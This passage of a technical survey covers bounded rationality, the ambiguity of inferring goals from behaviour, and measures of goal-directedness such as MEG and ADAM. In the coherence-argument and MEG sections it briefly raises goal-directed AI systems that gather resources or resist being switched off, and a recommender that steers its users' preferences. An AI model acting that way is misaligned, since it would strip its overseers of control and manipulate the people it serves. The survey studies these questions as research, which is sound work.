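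With unlimited memory, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one, because a random policy is a mixture of deterministic policies. The driver's best policy, however, is random and strictly better than either of the deterministic policies available. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this problem to show that memory limits also complicate the attribution of beliefs. In their framework, an agent with unlimited cognition can always be described as holding beliefs that it updates by a form of Bayes's rule, but the driver cannot be described this way. The driver also shows that random behaviour is not always a sign of weak optimisation, since no agent with the same memory could do better.

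### Reasoning without knowing all of mathematics

Standard decision theory also assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every mathematical truth and every consequence of its beliefs. For example, the laws of probability require the agent to give logically equivalent statements the same probability, but finding out that two statements are equivalent can take a lot of computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that estimates made with limited computation cannot be expected to obey these laws.

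Omniscience can even be contradictory if the environment contains a copy of the agent. Suppose somebody runs the agent's program in advance and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes the program does not choose. An agent that could work out every mathematical fact would know which box held the dollar and take it, but then the dollar would be in the other box.

Logical induction, a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, limits how much an agent can be exploited instead of assuming that it is omniscient. As Levine describes it, a logical inductor gives each mathematical statement a price every day, as if it were a share that pays \$1 if the statement turns out to be true, while a slow process of deduction keeps proving new theorems. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader with bounded risk can make an unlimited profit. A trader is any strategy that a computer can carry out in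 polynomial time.

For instance, suppose the inductor kept charging 5 cents for each of a series of claims that some distant digit of $\pi$ is a 7, although about one in ten turned out to be true. A trader who kept buying a few at a time would gain about 5 cents per claim on average, with no limit on the total. The inductor must therefore eventually correct the price, even though it can't calculate the digits in time. Unlike the Dutch book arguments, this condition allows sure losses as long as they are limited, and it applies only to traders who can compute their strategies quickly.

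*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach of logical induction from beliefs to choices. Roughly, it requires the agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those that promise high rewards and prove reliable in the tests. Suppose the agent chooses each day between 40 cents and a closed box, which contains a dollar if the answer to some difficult calculation is an even number. A hypothesis might recommend the box and promise an average of 50 cents. If the box does pay that much on average when the agent tests the hypothesis, the agent cannot keep choosing the 40 cents. The agent never has to do the calculation or assign a probability to the answer.

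This theory also applies when the environment predicts the agent, as other players do in a game. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about which strategies such agents can converge to when they play each other. Folk theorems typically allow many outcomes, so knowing that the players are rational in this sense may not be enough to predict what they will do.

The guarantees of both theories hold only in the limit, so an agent could choose badly for its first million decisions and still satisfy them. *ARCHES* makes a related criticism of logical induction, that it puts no upper bound on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

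### One theory or several

McGregor and colleagues describe bounded rationality as optimality within a restricted class of policies. This covers the absent-minded driver, whose memory is restricted, and bounded optimality, which restricts the agent to programs that its machine can run. It also covers Ortega and Braun's agent if one replaces the penalty on divergence with a fixed limit. It doesn't naturally cover logical induction, which imposes a condition on an infinite sequence of prices and doesn't maximise anything. The description leaves the restriction unspecified, and the models it covers differ in what they restrict.

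These differences affect predictions. Suppose a machine picks the better of two options, with utilities 1 and 0, about 88% of the time. It might favour neither option by default and have $\beta = 2$, or it might pick the better option 73% of the time by default and have $\beta = 1$. Or it might take three random draws and keep the best. If we double the utility of the better option, the machine will pick it 98% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second. In the third case, the machine will still pick that option about 88% of the time, because its choice depends only on which option is better, not on how much better.

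"Bounded rationality" is therefore a family of theories. Each makes definite predictions once someone specifies its free parameters, such as the machine, the memory, the default and $\beta$, or the class of traders. If researchers can measure these independently, for instance by counting a program's computations, the agent's choices provide a real test of the theory. But almost any behaviour will look like the best that some limited agent could do if researchers fit the parameters to it afterwards.

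## Why behaviour alone does not determine a goal

If every system counts as pursuing some goal, then defining agents as systems that pursue goals excludes nothing. The standard models have this problem, because with enough freedom in choosing the utility function or reward, one can make even a stone's behaviour optimal. A related problem affects systems that clearly have goals. Someone who knew what a person would do in every situation could still explain that behaviour by very different goals, including opposite ones.

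### A utility function for a twitching robot

In 2018 Rohin Shah used the first problem to criticise the argument that advanced AI systems will be expected-utility maximisers and therefore dangerous. According to AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, the danger is that highly intelligent systems with goals different from ours will probably be better than us at achieving their goals. Thornley objected that an agent can avoid exploitation without complete preferences, but Shah's criticism applies even if the preferences are complete.

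Suppose a robot only twitches. We record everything it does and observes for an hour, then define a utility function that gives 1 to this history and 0 to every other. The robot has achieved the highest possible utility, but we wouldn't expect it to gather resources or resist being switched off. So the fact that a system maximises some utility function doesn't show that it has a goal in the ordinary sense. Advanced AI systems may still have goals, but to argue that they do, we need other premises, such as facts about how people train them.

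In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts the construction and extends it to every object in the universe, but argues that it leaves out whether modelling a system as maximising expected utility is a good idea. If it is a good idea for someone, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to that person. Modelling the robot this way is not a good idea, because we could write down its utility function only after seeing the twitches. The same objection applies to Dennett's lectern and to two examples from Abel and colleagues: a broken thermostat with the goal of always setting the temperature to 20°C, and a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Several researchers have since tried to measure how useful such a description is.

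### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal in a known MDP. Let $Q_R(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards, when the reward function is $R$. Then $\pi$ is optimal exactly when

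$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

Both sides of these inequalities are weighted sums of rewards. If two reward functions satisfy the inequalities, their sum does too, so there are usually many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere is always a solution, because every policy then has the same return and is therefore optimal.

Ng and Russell responded by treating the choice among these reward functions as a further optimisation problem, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. For example, an algorithm can look for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the modeller supplies the preference for a wide margin, since reward functions with narrower margins fit the behaviour equally well.

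Some ambiguity, such as the scale of the rewards, is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policies are better. More serious ambiguity arises when we watch an agent in only one environment. A commuter who walks to work along a river might enjoy the river or might just be taking the shortest route. If a shorter route opens through the town, the commuter's choice will help us distinguish these explanations. In principle, watching an optimal agent in every possible environment would remove this kind of ambiguity. But real agents have false beliefs and make mistakes, and both add further ambiguity.

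### Attributing beliefs and a goal together

Someone carrying an umbrella might expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sunshine and want shade. We can't infer either the belief or the desire from the behaviour without knowing the other. McGregor, timorl and Virgo therefore attribute both at once, using only a system's inputs and outputs.

A transducer $\pi$ represents the system as a probability distribution over its next output and a rule that gives a new transducer for each output it might produce and each input it might then receive. For instance, a thermostat that has just read 15°C is a transducer that outputs "on" with certainty. If its next reading is 22°C, it becomes a transducer that outputs "off". The definition describes transducers in terms of other transducers and has no starting case, but a mathematical technique called coinduction makes such definitions rigorous. A transducer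 contains the same information as a policy over complete histories, so it includes how the system would respond to inputs it never receives.

The other half of the framework is the teleo-environment, from the Greek *telos*, a goal. This is a transducer that takes the system's actions as inputs. At each step it produces an observation, which the system receives, and a signal for "success" or "nothing", which the system does not receive. The system's score is the probability that success occurs at least once. If a policy $\pi$ has the highest possible score in a teleo-environment $\varepsilon$, McGregor and colleagues allow us to say that the system believes its surroundings work like $\varepsilon$ and wants success to occur. The real surroundings may be completely different. For example, a moth's behaviour as it circles a lamp might be optimal for a world in which the light is the moon.

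Many teleo-environments usually fit the same policy. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength, because it reflects Dennett's view that the intentional stance is optional. However, an attribution made at one moment should be connected to those made later. Their framework does this through what they call value-laden filtering. The system updates its beliefs on what it has done and observed, as in ordinary Bayesian updating, but it must also assume that success has not yet occurred, even though it cannot see whether it has.

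In one example, an agent's first step either succeeds and leads to environment X, or fails and leads to environment Y. In X the agent must take action A to succeed a second time, while in Y it must take action B to succeed at all. It cannot tell the two apart, and X has a probability of 90%. If the agent's goal is to succeed at least once, its best choice is B, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer who applied Bayes's rule to the agent's actions and observations would conclude that it is 90% sure of being in X, and might wrongly expect it to take A. The agent's choice is like that of someone who wants at least one message to reach a friend who is probably at home but may be at a hotel. After posting a letter to the friend's home, the sender should phone the hotel, because the letter is enough if the friend is at home.

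The reason becomes clear if we split up the probability of ever succeeding:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{success now}) + \Pr(\text{nothing now}) \cdot \Pr(\text{success later} \mid \text{nothing now}).$$

Later actions affect only the last factor, which is already written as if nothing had happened yet. If the agent had a better way to continue from that point, we could splice it into the original policy and get a higher score, so the original policy would not have been optimal. Therefore, a policy that is optimal for a teleo-environment remains optimal, after each step, for the environment updated in this way. This argument works only if the agent could follow the spliced policy, which memory limits such as the absent-minded driver's can prevent.

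We can also keep Bayes's rule and change the goal. Suppose we describe the same agent as believing that success can happen only once, so that nothing it does in X matters any more. On this description, the agent takes B even though it is 90% sure it is in X, whereas under value-laden filtering it acts as if it were certain it is in Y. Both descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour, so behaviour does not determine even how confident the agent is about where it is.

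### Which policies a goal can single out

Goal-directed behaviour might still have some feature that random or aimless behaviour lacks. Requiring only that a policy be optimal cannot reveal such a feature, because every policy is optimal in a "doom" environment where success never occurs, just as every policy is optimal under a zero reward. A stricter test requires that the policy be the only optimal one in some teleo-environment, so that anyone who knew the goal and beliefs could work out exactly what the system would do. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that, among all possible policies, exactly the deterministic ones pass this test.

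A random policy cannot be the only optimal policy because it is a mixture of other policies. At least one of those must do at least as well as their average.

McGregor and colleagues construct a test for a deterministic policy. The environment sends random observations and gives a 3/4 chance of success at every step, as long as the system has done exactly what the policy would. After the first departure, success is impossible. The policy itself eventually succeeds with probability 1, because its chance of having had no success after $n$ steps is $(1/4)^n$. A system that always departs from it at the third action has a 1/64 chance of never succeeding, which is $(1/4)^3$. Any other departure that might happen also leaves some chance of never succeeding. The test would not work if success were certain at some step, because the system could then do anything afterwards without lowering its chance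 of success.

The theorem classifies systems oddly. A robot that follows a fixed script of twitches passes the test, as does a stone that always falls, but a chess program that tosses a coin between two equally good moves does not. Determinism is clearly not what people mean by agency, so the special feature of agents would have to be something else. McGregor and colleagues point out that their framework cannot rank attributions, so it cannot represent Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that it will rarely be useful to explain a real agent's actions by its belief that any other action would ruin its chances.

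The framework also ignores how an agent represents its beliefs. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a person knows that a jar holds seven biscuits but has not worked out that the number of biscuits squared is 49. Both beliefs describe the same situation, so they are identical in a teleo-environment. The framework therefore cannot use the difference between them to explain why a person immediately says how many biscuits there are but gets the square of that number wrong.

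### Separating a goal from the flaws in pursuing it

People don't pursue their goals perfectly. To account for this, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and weaknesses. An observer who knows the person's policy $\pi$ completely must find a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

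Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because some planner always ignores the reward and produces $\pi$. Occam's razor, the usual remedy for having too many hypotheses, gives little help here. Suppose that Anna sets her alarm for six every evening, then switches it off every morning and sleeps until eight. The first row below is how most people would explain this. The next three are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, and the last reverses the sign of everything in the first.

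| Planner | Reward function | Description of Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sensibly in the evening but gives in to tiredness in the morning | High for getting up at six | She wants to get up early but lacks willpower |
| Produces Anna's actual policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Anna does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
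| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Anna does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do anything else and always fails |
| Reverses the reward, then acts like the first planner | Low for getting up at six | She hates getting up early, tries to do it anyway and lacks the willpower |

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so a simpler pair has a shorter program. A short program can compute $\pi$ from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward, and another short program can build each of the degenerate pairs from $\pi$. In any reasonable programming language, the programs for the degenerate pairs are therefore at most a few bits longer than the shortest program for a pair that fits. Reversing both signs also takes only a short program, so the first and last explanations of Anna have nearly the same length.

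This does not yet prove that Occam's razor favours the wrong answer. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, as it does for AIXI, a pair only ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times more probable. The sensible pair could be the shortest, particularly if the brain contains something like a planner and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, but they call this a conjecture and their evidence for it is mostly qualitative.

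Some of this evidence concerns how much detail a sensible pair must contain. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lotteries in 1974, the participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A description of Anna that matches somebody's judgement therefore contains information about that person as well as about Anna. This makes the conjecture plausible, but there may be a simple theory of human planning that nobody has found.

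The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because there is no general reason for one sign to take fewer bits than the other. Guessing the wrong sign can also greatly reduce the expected return. Suppose an assistant wants to help Anna and cannot rule out either $R$ or $-R$. Let $M$ be the difference in expected return between the best and worst policies under $R$. If the assistant's policy falls short of the best by $x$ under $R$, it falls short by $M - x$ under $-R$, where the worst policy has become the best. It therefore loses at least $M/2$ in one of the two cases. Armstrong and Mindermann take a more general version of this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

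People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions and hold that nobody can learn them from observation alone. Even a weak assumption can rule out many possibilities. For instance, if we assume that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, we can reject the planner that always takes the worst action.

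### Ways to exclude trivial goals

One option is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. Suppose that a robot can stay in any room or move to the next one, and that its reward depends only on the room it is in. If it keeps walking back and forth between two rooms, this cannot be optimal for a reward that is higher in one of them, because the robot would do better to stay there. The restriction therefore lets us rule out some reward functions from behaviour. However, a reward that is the same in every room still fits, so we have to exclude complete indifference separately. The restriction also excludes some real goals, such as the wish to go for a walk, so choosing the permitted variables also means choosing which goals the model can represent.

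Penalising complexity gives us a good reason not to attribute a goal to the twitching robot. A thousand random twitches, each to the left or the right, take about a thousand bits to record, and a utility function that picks out exactly those twitches is no shorter. A chess program's goal of winning, by contrast, takes far fewer bits than a list of its moves in every position. But a penalty on the utility function alone favours the zero reward, which is simpler than any other. If we penalise the planner as well, we face the degenerate pairs again. We can use simplicity to show that the behaviour has a short description, but not to identify which part of that description is the goal.

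A third possibility is to assume a particular kind of bounded rationality, which means fixing the planner in advance. The standard choice in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, which is Ortega and Braun's formula with an even default. The agent's choices then determine only the product $\beta U$. Doubling the utilities and halving $\beta$ leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both, so we have to assume that $\beta$ is positive. The larger danger is that the assumption of noisy rationality is false. Suppose that someone who is trying to give up smoking accepts nine out of ten cigarettes. With $\beta = 2$, we would infer that smoking is worth about 1.1 more to this person than refusing, and more observations of the same kind would only increase our confidence in that estimate.

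Better models of specific biases reduce such errors. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Researchers might also be able to explain many biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and object that it would treat evolution's goals as roughly the same as ours. McGregor and colleagues suspect that bounded rationality could help identify the more natural attributions, but they have only begun to study it.

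The last option is to intervene and see how the behaviour changes, as with the commuter's new route. This can distinguish goals that lead to the same actions in one environment, but it still requires assumptions about the planner. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged in every environment, so even if we tested Anna in all of them, the results would fit both the original pair and the reversed one. Likewise, McGregor and colleagues assume that the observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, yet many attributions still fit. To narrow them further, an experimenter has to assume something about how competent the system is, or examine and change the mechanisms inside it.

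## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

We can always find a goal that makes a system's behaviour optimal, but some goals help us predict the behaviour and others only restate it afterwards. Dennett used this difference to distinguish a chess computer from a lectern. Measuring it requires a baseline that the goal must predict better than. One approach uses simple rules of reaction as the baseline, and another uses pure chance. A third counts how few policies would do as well by luck.

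### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the view that one can describe every physical system as either a device or an agent. A device description gives the system's output for each input, while an agent description gives a function that the system optimises, from which we have to work out the outputs. The device description is better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the path is a parabola. For a thermostat, the device description "heat when the temperature is below the set point" and the agent description "keep the temperature near the set point" are about equally simple. The Go program AlphaGo contains a neural network that plays well without searching ahead. The device description of this network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but the agent description is just that it wants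 to win at Go.

To compare the descriptions, Orseau and colleagues build two mixtures. The device mixture $M_d$ is a weighted average of the probabilities that many different input-output rules give to what the system did. The agent mixture $M_g$ is the same kind of average over goal-seekers. If we start out thinking that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)},$$

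where $x$ is the sequence of inputs and $y$ the sequence of outputs. The averaging matters because a rule or goal that fits the behaviour perfectly contributes only its own weight. If that weight is tiny, as it would be for a goal invented to match a thousand random twitches, the perfect fit is worth very little.

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a floor of square cells with walls and four balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device responds only to its context, which is its last move and the kind of cell it is facing. Four moves and six kinds of cell give 24 possible contexts. They average over all the ways in which a device might choose in each context, including random ones, and the average works like a simple learner. If the system has been in a context $n$ times and made a certain move $k$ times there, the average gives that move a probability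 of $(k+1)/(n+4)$ next time. This is 1/4 on the first visit, and 7/10 after six visits with the same move each time.

In Orseau and colleagues' model, an agent wants to reach one of four balloons. For each balloon, they calculate the best moves from every position. The agent makes one of these moves with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and another move with probability $\varepsilon$. The mixture averages the resulting move probabilities over the four balloons and all values of $\varepsilon$. The agent chooses at random between equally good moves, so a system that does the same can still count as an agent, although it fails the uniqueness test that every deterministic policy passes.

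Each result is a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the mixture gave to the whole run. Lower numbers are better, and a mixture that scores 1 lower than another gave the run about 2.7 times as high a probability.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Follows the walls, turning when it faces one | 20.09 | 45.55 |
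| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Guessing evenly among the four moves gives a log loss of $\log 4$, or about 1.39, per step, and 34.7 over the circling run. The device mixture did much better than this, and the agent mixture slightly worse. The wall-follower looks a little more purposeful and could be described as wanting to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four goals, so we can't tell from the run how well that goal would have predicted the moves.

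The two trips to a balloon are more surprising, because the direct route favours the agent description by about 940 to 1 and the poor route by nearly 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the detours. A longer run also gives the evidence more time to accumulate. The probability therefore measures how confident we should be that the system is an agent, and it can be higher for a clumsy agent than for a skilful one.

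In the run with two destinations, whether the system was classed as an agent or a device depended on whether Orseau and colleagues let an agent change its goal. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the agent mixture scores 92.14, far worse than the device's 64.49, because the route is a very poor way to reach any single balloon. They then allowed the agent to change its goal at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, since people often change their minds partway. This improved the score to 30.30. If an agent never switches, allowing for switches adds at most $\log(t+1)$ to its score by step $t$. The mixture also tracked which balloon the system was heading for, and put nearly all its probability on the green one only once the triangle had entered the middle corridor.

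The random run shows a weakness of comparing only two hypotheses. Both mixtures predicted the run worse than uniform guessing, which would have had a loss of 138.6. Bayes's rule still gave the device description a probability of 92%, because it divides all the probability between the two hypotheses.

Four balloons and 24 contexts are also a small, hand-picked set. The natural generalisation would include every computable rule, weighted by program length as in AIXI. But a program that plans how to reach a goal is itself an input-output rule. The device mixture would therefore contain every agent, with a fixed addition to program length for describing a planner, and could never predict much worse than the agent mixture. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But agents' planning would not be penalised, so everything may then look like an agent. They propose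 to compensate by, for example, counting the length of the goal twice.

These penalties depend on how hard computation is for the observer, and no theorem determines them. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability that reflects the observer's knowledge and biases. Dennett's Martians, who can easily trace every finger movement, would have less use for the agent description than we do.

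### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) leave out the rival device and measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It applies to a causal model, which consists of variables, arrows from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

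The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a grid. A piece of cheese is to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees where the cheese is before moving left or right. The hypothesis is that the mouse has a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

To turn this hypothesis into predictions, we also have to say how competent the mouse is. MacDermott and colleagues avoid assuming any particular level. For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which adds no assumption beyond that level of success. In an MDP these are noisily rational policies $\pi_\beta$ like those of Ortega and Braun, with one value of the rationality parameter $\beta$ for each level. The score is that of the best predictor among them:

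$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and $k$ is the number of actions available, so $\log(1/k)$ is what even guessing would score.

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The model mouse does so with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta})$. To match 80%, the odds have to be 4 to 1, so $e^{2\beta} = 4$ and $\beta = \log 2$. The average log probability of the real mouse's moves is then

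$$0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 \approx -0.50.$$

Giving each action probability $\frac12$ yields an average log probability of $\log\frac12 \approx -0.69$, so the score is 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best prediction has $\beta = \infty$ and is always right, so its average log probability is 0 and the score is 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

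A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with $\beta = -\log 2$. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They add that one could attach a minus sign when a policy does worse than chance. The unsigned score doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal badly from pursuing its opposite well, the same ambiguity that made Anna's alarm clock hard to interpret.

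The maximisation over $\beta$ also makes the score independent of the scale of the utilities, since doubling them halves the best $\beta$. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often fix $\beta$ at 1 as a shortcut, but the score then depends on the scale. When the utilities double, the average log probability for the perfect mouse rises from −0.13 to −0.018, although its behaviour hasn't changed. For the 80% mouse it falls from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than the −0.69 for a coin toss.

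If the system's actions cannot affect the utility, the score is zero. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it chooses evenly among the actions, which predicts behaviour no better than chance. The maximum score is the sum of $\log k$ over all the decisions. A longer task can therefore produce a higher score, so comparing the raw scores of systems with different tasks would be misleading.

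MEG compares a goal only with chance, so it can overrate simple mechanisms. If the modeller lists the stone's two actions as "fall" and "stay put", the hypothesis that the stone wants to be on the ground predicts its behaviour perfectly, because it always falls. The stone then scores 0.69, as much as the perfect mouse. It scores zero only if the modeller gives it a single action. A device mixture would learn "always fall" as easily as any goal, so the goal would gain no such advantage. MEG captures Dennett's requirement that a goal predict well, but not his requirement that it add to what we already knew from a simpler description.

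### When nobody knows the goal

We may suspect that a system is pursuing a goal without knowing which one. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, they choose a set of target variables and take the highest score that any utility function of those variables achieves. Rescaling a utility function doesn't change its score, so if the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are just three functions to try, in which the mouse wants the cheese, wants to miss it, or doesn't care.

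This version of MEG comes with a theorem about means and ends. Suppose that a system's decisions $D$ affect some distant target $T$ only through an intermediate set of variables $S$, and that nothing else links them once $S$ is known. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

The utility over $T$ that best predicts the behaviour can be converted into a utility over $S$ by giving each value of $S$ the average utility that follows from it. Each action keeps the same expected utility, so the new utility predicts the behaviour equally well, and some other utility over $S$ might predict it better. MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate goals pseudo-terminal, because the behaviour looks as if the system wanted them for their own sake. An agent with a goal for next week must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer needn't wait until next week for evidence.

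The condition on $S$ is strict. Suppose a commuter takes whichever of two roads is clear, and each is blocked on half of all days. The goal of arriving on time predicts the commuter's choice perfectly. Being on the main road is a step towards that goal, but a liking for the main road predicts nothing, because the commuter is there only half the time. The theorem doesn't apply because the traffic affects both the choice of road and the time of arrival. It applies again if we add the state of the traffic to $S$.

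MacDermott and colleagues ran two experiments in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. They calculated MEG both for these rewards and for the best-fitting utility that a small neural network could find.

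One experiment replaced more and more of the best policy's moves with random ones. Both scores fell towards zero, since behaviour close to random doesn't fit any goal. The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge, and measured the best policy each time. The score for the actual rewards fell, because doing well is weaker evidence of trying when many policies do well, but the score for the best-fitting utility stayed high.

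The score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the actual rewards did. The researchers had calculated this policy to be optimal for the larger region, yet a narrower goal, which the agent had never been given, scored higher. MEG can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to discover goals. The search for a utility can also stop short of the best one, so in practice the result is a lower bound on the score.

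### Counting the policies that do as well

MEG can avoid trivial goals by leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents for AI safety, instead proposes penalising complicated goals. A system scores higher when fewer randomly chosen policies would achieve the goal as well as it does, and the goal's complexity is subtracted from the score. In an early version of this measure, Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, scored an agent's program against a baseline mixture of policies, with the goal and beliefs given in advance. The later version, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), also searches for the goal and beliefs. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes ADAM's definition as tentative.

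ADAM scores each candidate interpretation of a policy, which consists of a utility function and a prior over environments. In the main version, the score is the length in bits of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as the observed one, minus the length of the shortest description of the utility function and prior together. Some variants replace the program length with the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well, where policies with short programs are more likely to be drawn. The policy's score is the highest score of any interpretation.

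If only one random policy in $2^{100}$ did as well as the observed one, and the goal and prior took 30 bits to describe, the policy would score at least 70. The twitching robot scores almost nothing, because a utility that rewards exactly its twitches takes about as many bits to describe as it gains from being hard to satisfy by chance. The zero reward gains no bits, since every policy satisfies it. Reversing the sign of a goal doesn't help either, since almost any policy does at least as well as one that comes last. ADAM therefore rejects the reversed explanation of Anna, which MEG cannot do without the added minus sign. ADAM does this by assuming that agents tend to succeed at what they want, which Armstrong and Mindermann would call a normative assumption.

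No computable policy can score much more than the length of its program in bits, so Kosoy interprets the score as roughly how many of those bits contribute to the policy's agency. AIXI, which no program can match, has an infinite score. Changing the universal machine alters a score by at most a constant, an advantage over Legg and Hutter's measure, which has no such guarantee. ADAM fits the prior to the policy, so an AIXI that avoids most actions because it expects them to lead to hell gets credit for acting sensibly on that expectation.

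Because program length ignores running time, the measure can give low scores to systems that most people would call agents. A chess program that searches every possible continuation would play perfectly given enough time, and it is only slightly longer than the rules of the game. Since such a short program can match the best chess program in the world, excellent chess earns a low score. A reader raised the general problem in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, pointing out that explicit optimisation algorithms are simple. Kosoy agreed, called the version without limits on computation a toy model, and suggested replacing program length with a complexity measure that includes computing time.

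Kosoy also hopes to recover an agent's utility function from its policy, and doesn't expect this to work for a rock. For the ideal case, in which the policy is exactly AIXI's and the prior is known, Kosoy conjectured that the utility function would be essentially unique. Another reader noticed that this is false as stated, because the policy remains optimal if one changes the utility of situations that the agent's own choices keep it from reaching. Kosoy suggested ways to repair the conjecture but did not prove a repaired version. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so ADAM cannot be computed exactly and, unlike the other two measures, has not been tested in experiments.

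### What the modeller has to choose

A MEG score depends heavily on the target variables. If the targets include the system's own actions and the utility can be any function of them, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. A mouse looking for water, on the other hand, may score close to zero if the only target is cheese. The score can also depend on how finely we divide up the outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that a system may have goals even when this evidence is lacking.

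The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. Imagine two mice that behave identically everywhere except at the entrance to a building. One enters a wing with a maze full of cheese and always takes the best path, while the other enters an empty wing. The first mouse gets a high score for cheese because every turn in the maze adds to it. In the empty wing, no turn affects how much cheese the mouse gets, so the second mouse can score at most 0.69, for its choice at the entrance. If someone carried it to the other wing, it would behave exactly like the first. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two nearly identical policies can receive arbitrarily different scores in this way.

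Calculating MEG requires running other policies in the system's environment to find out what they would achieve, so recordings of its behaviour are not enough. The calculation may be intractable in large environments.

### No cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections use variations on the mouse example. In one, there is no cheese, so every policy is equally good at getting it and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They infer that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

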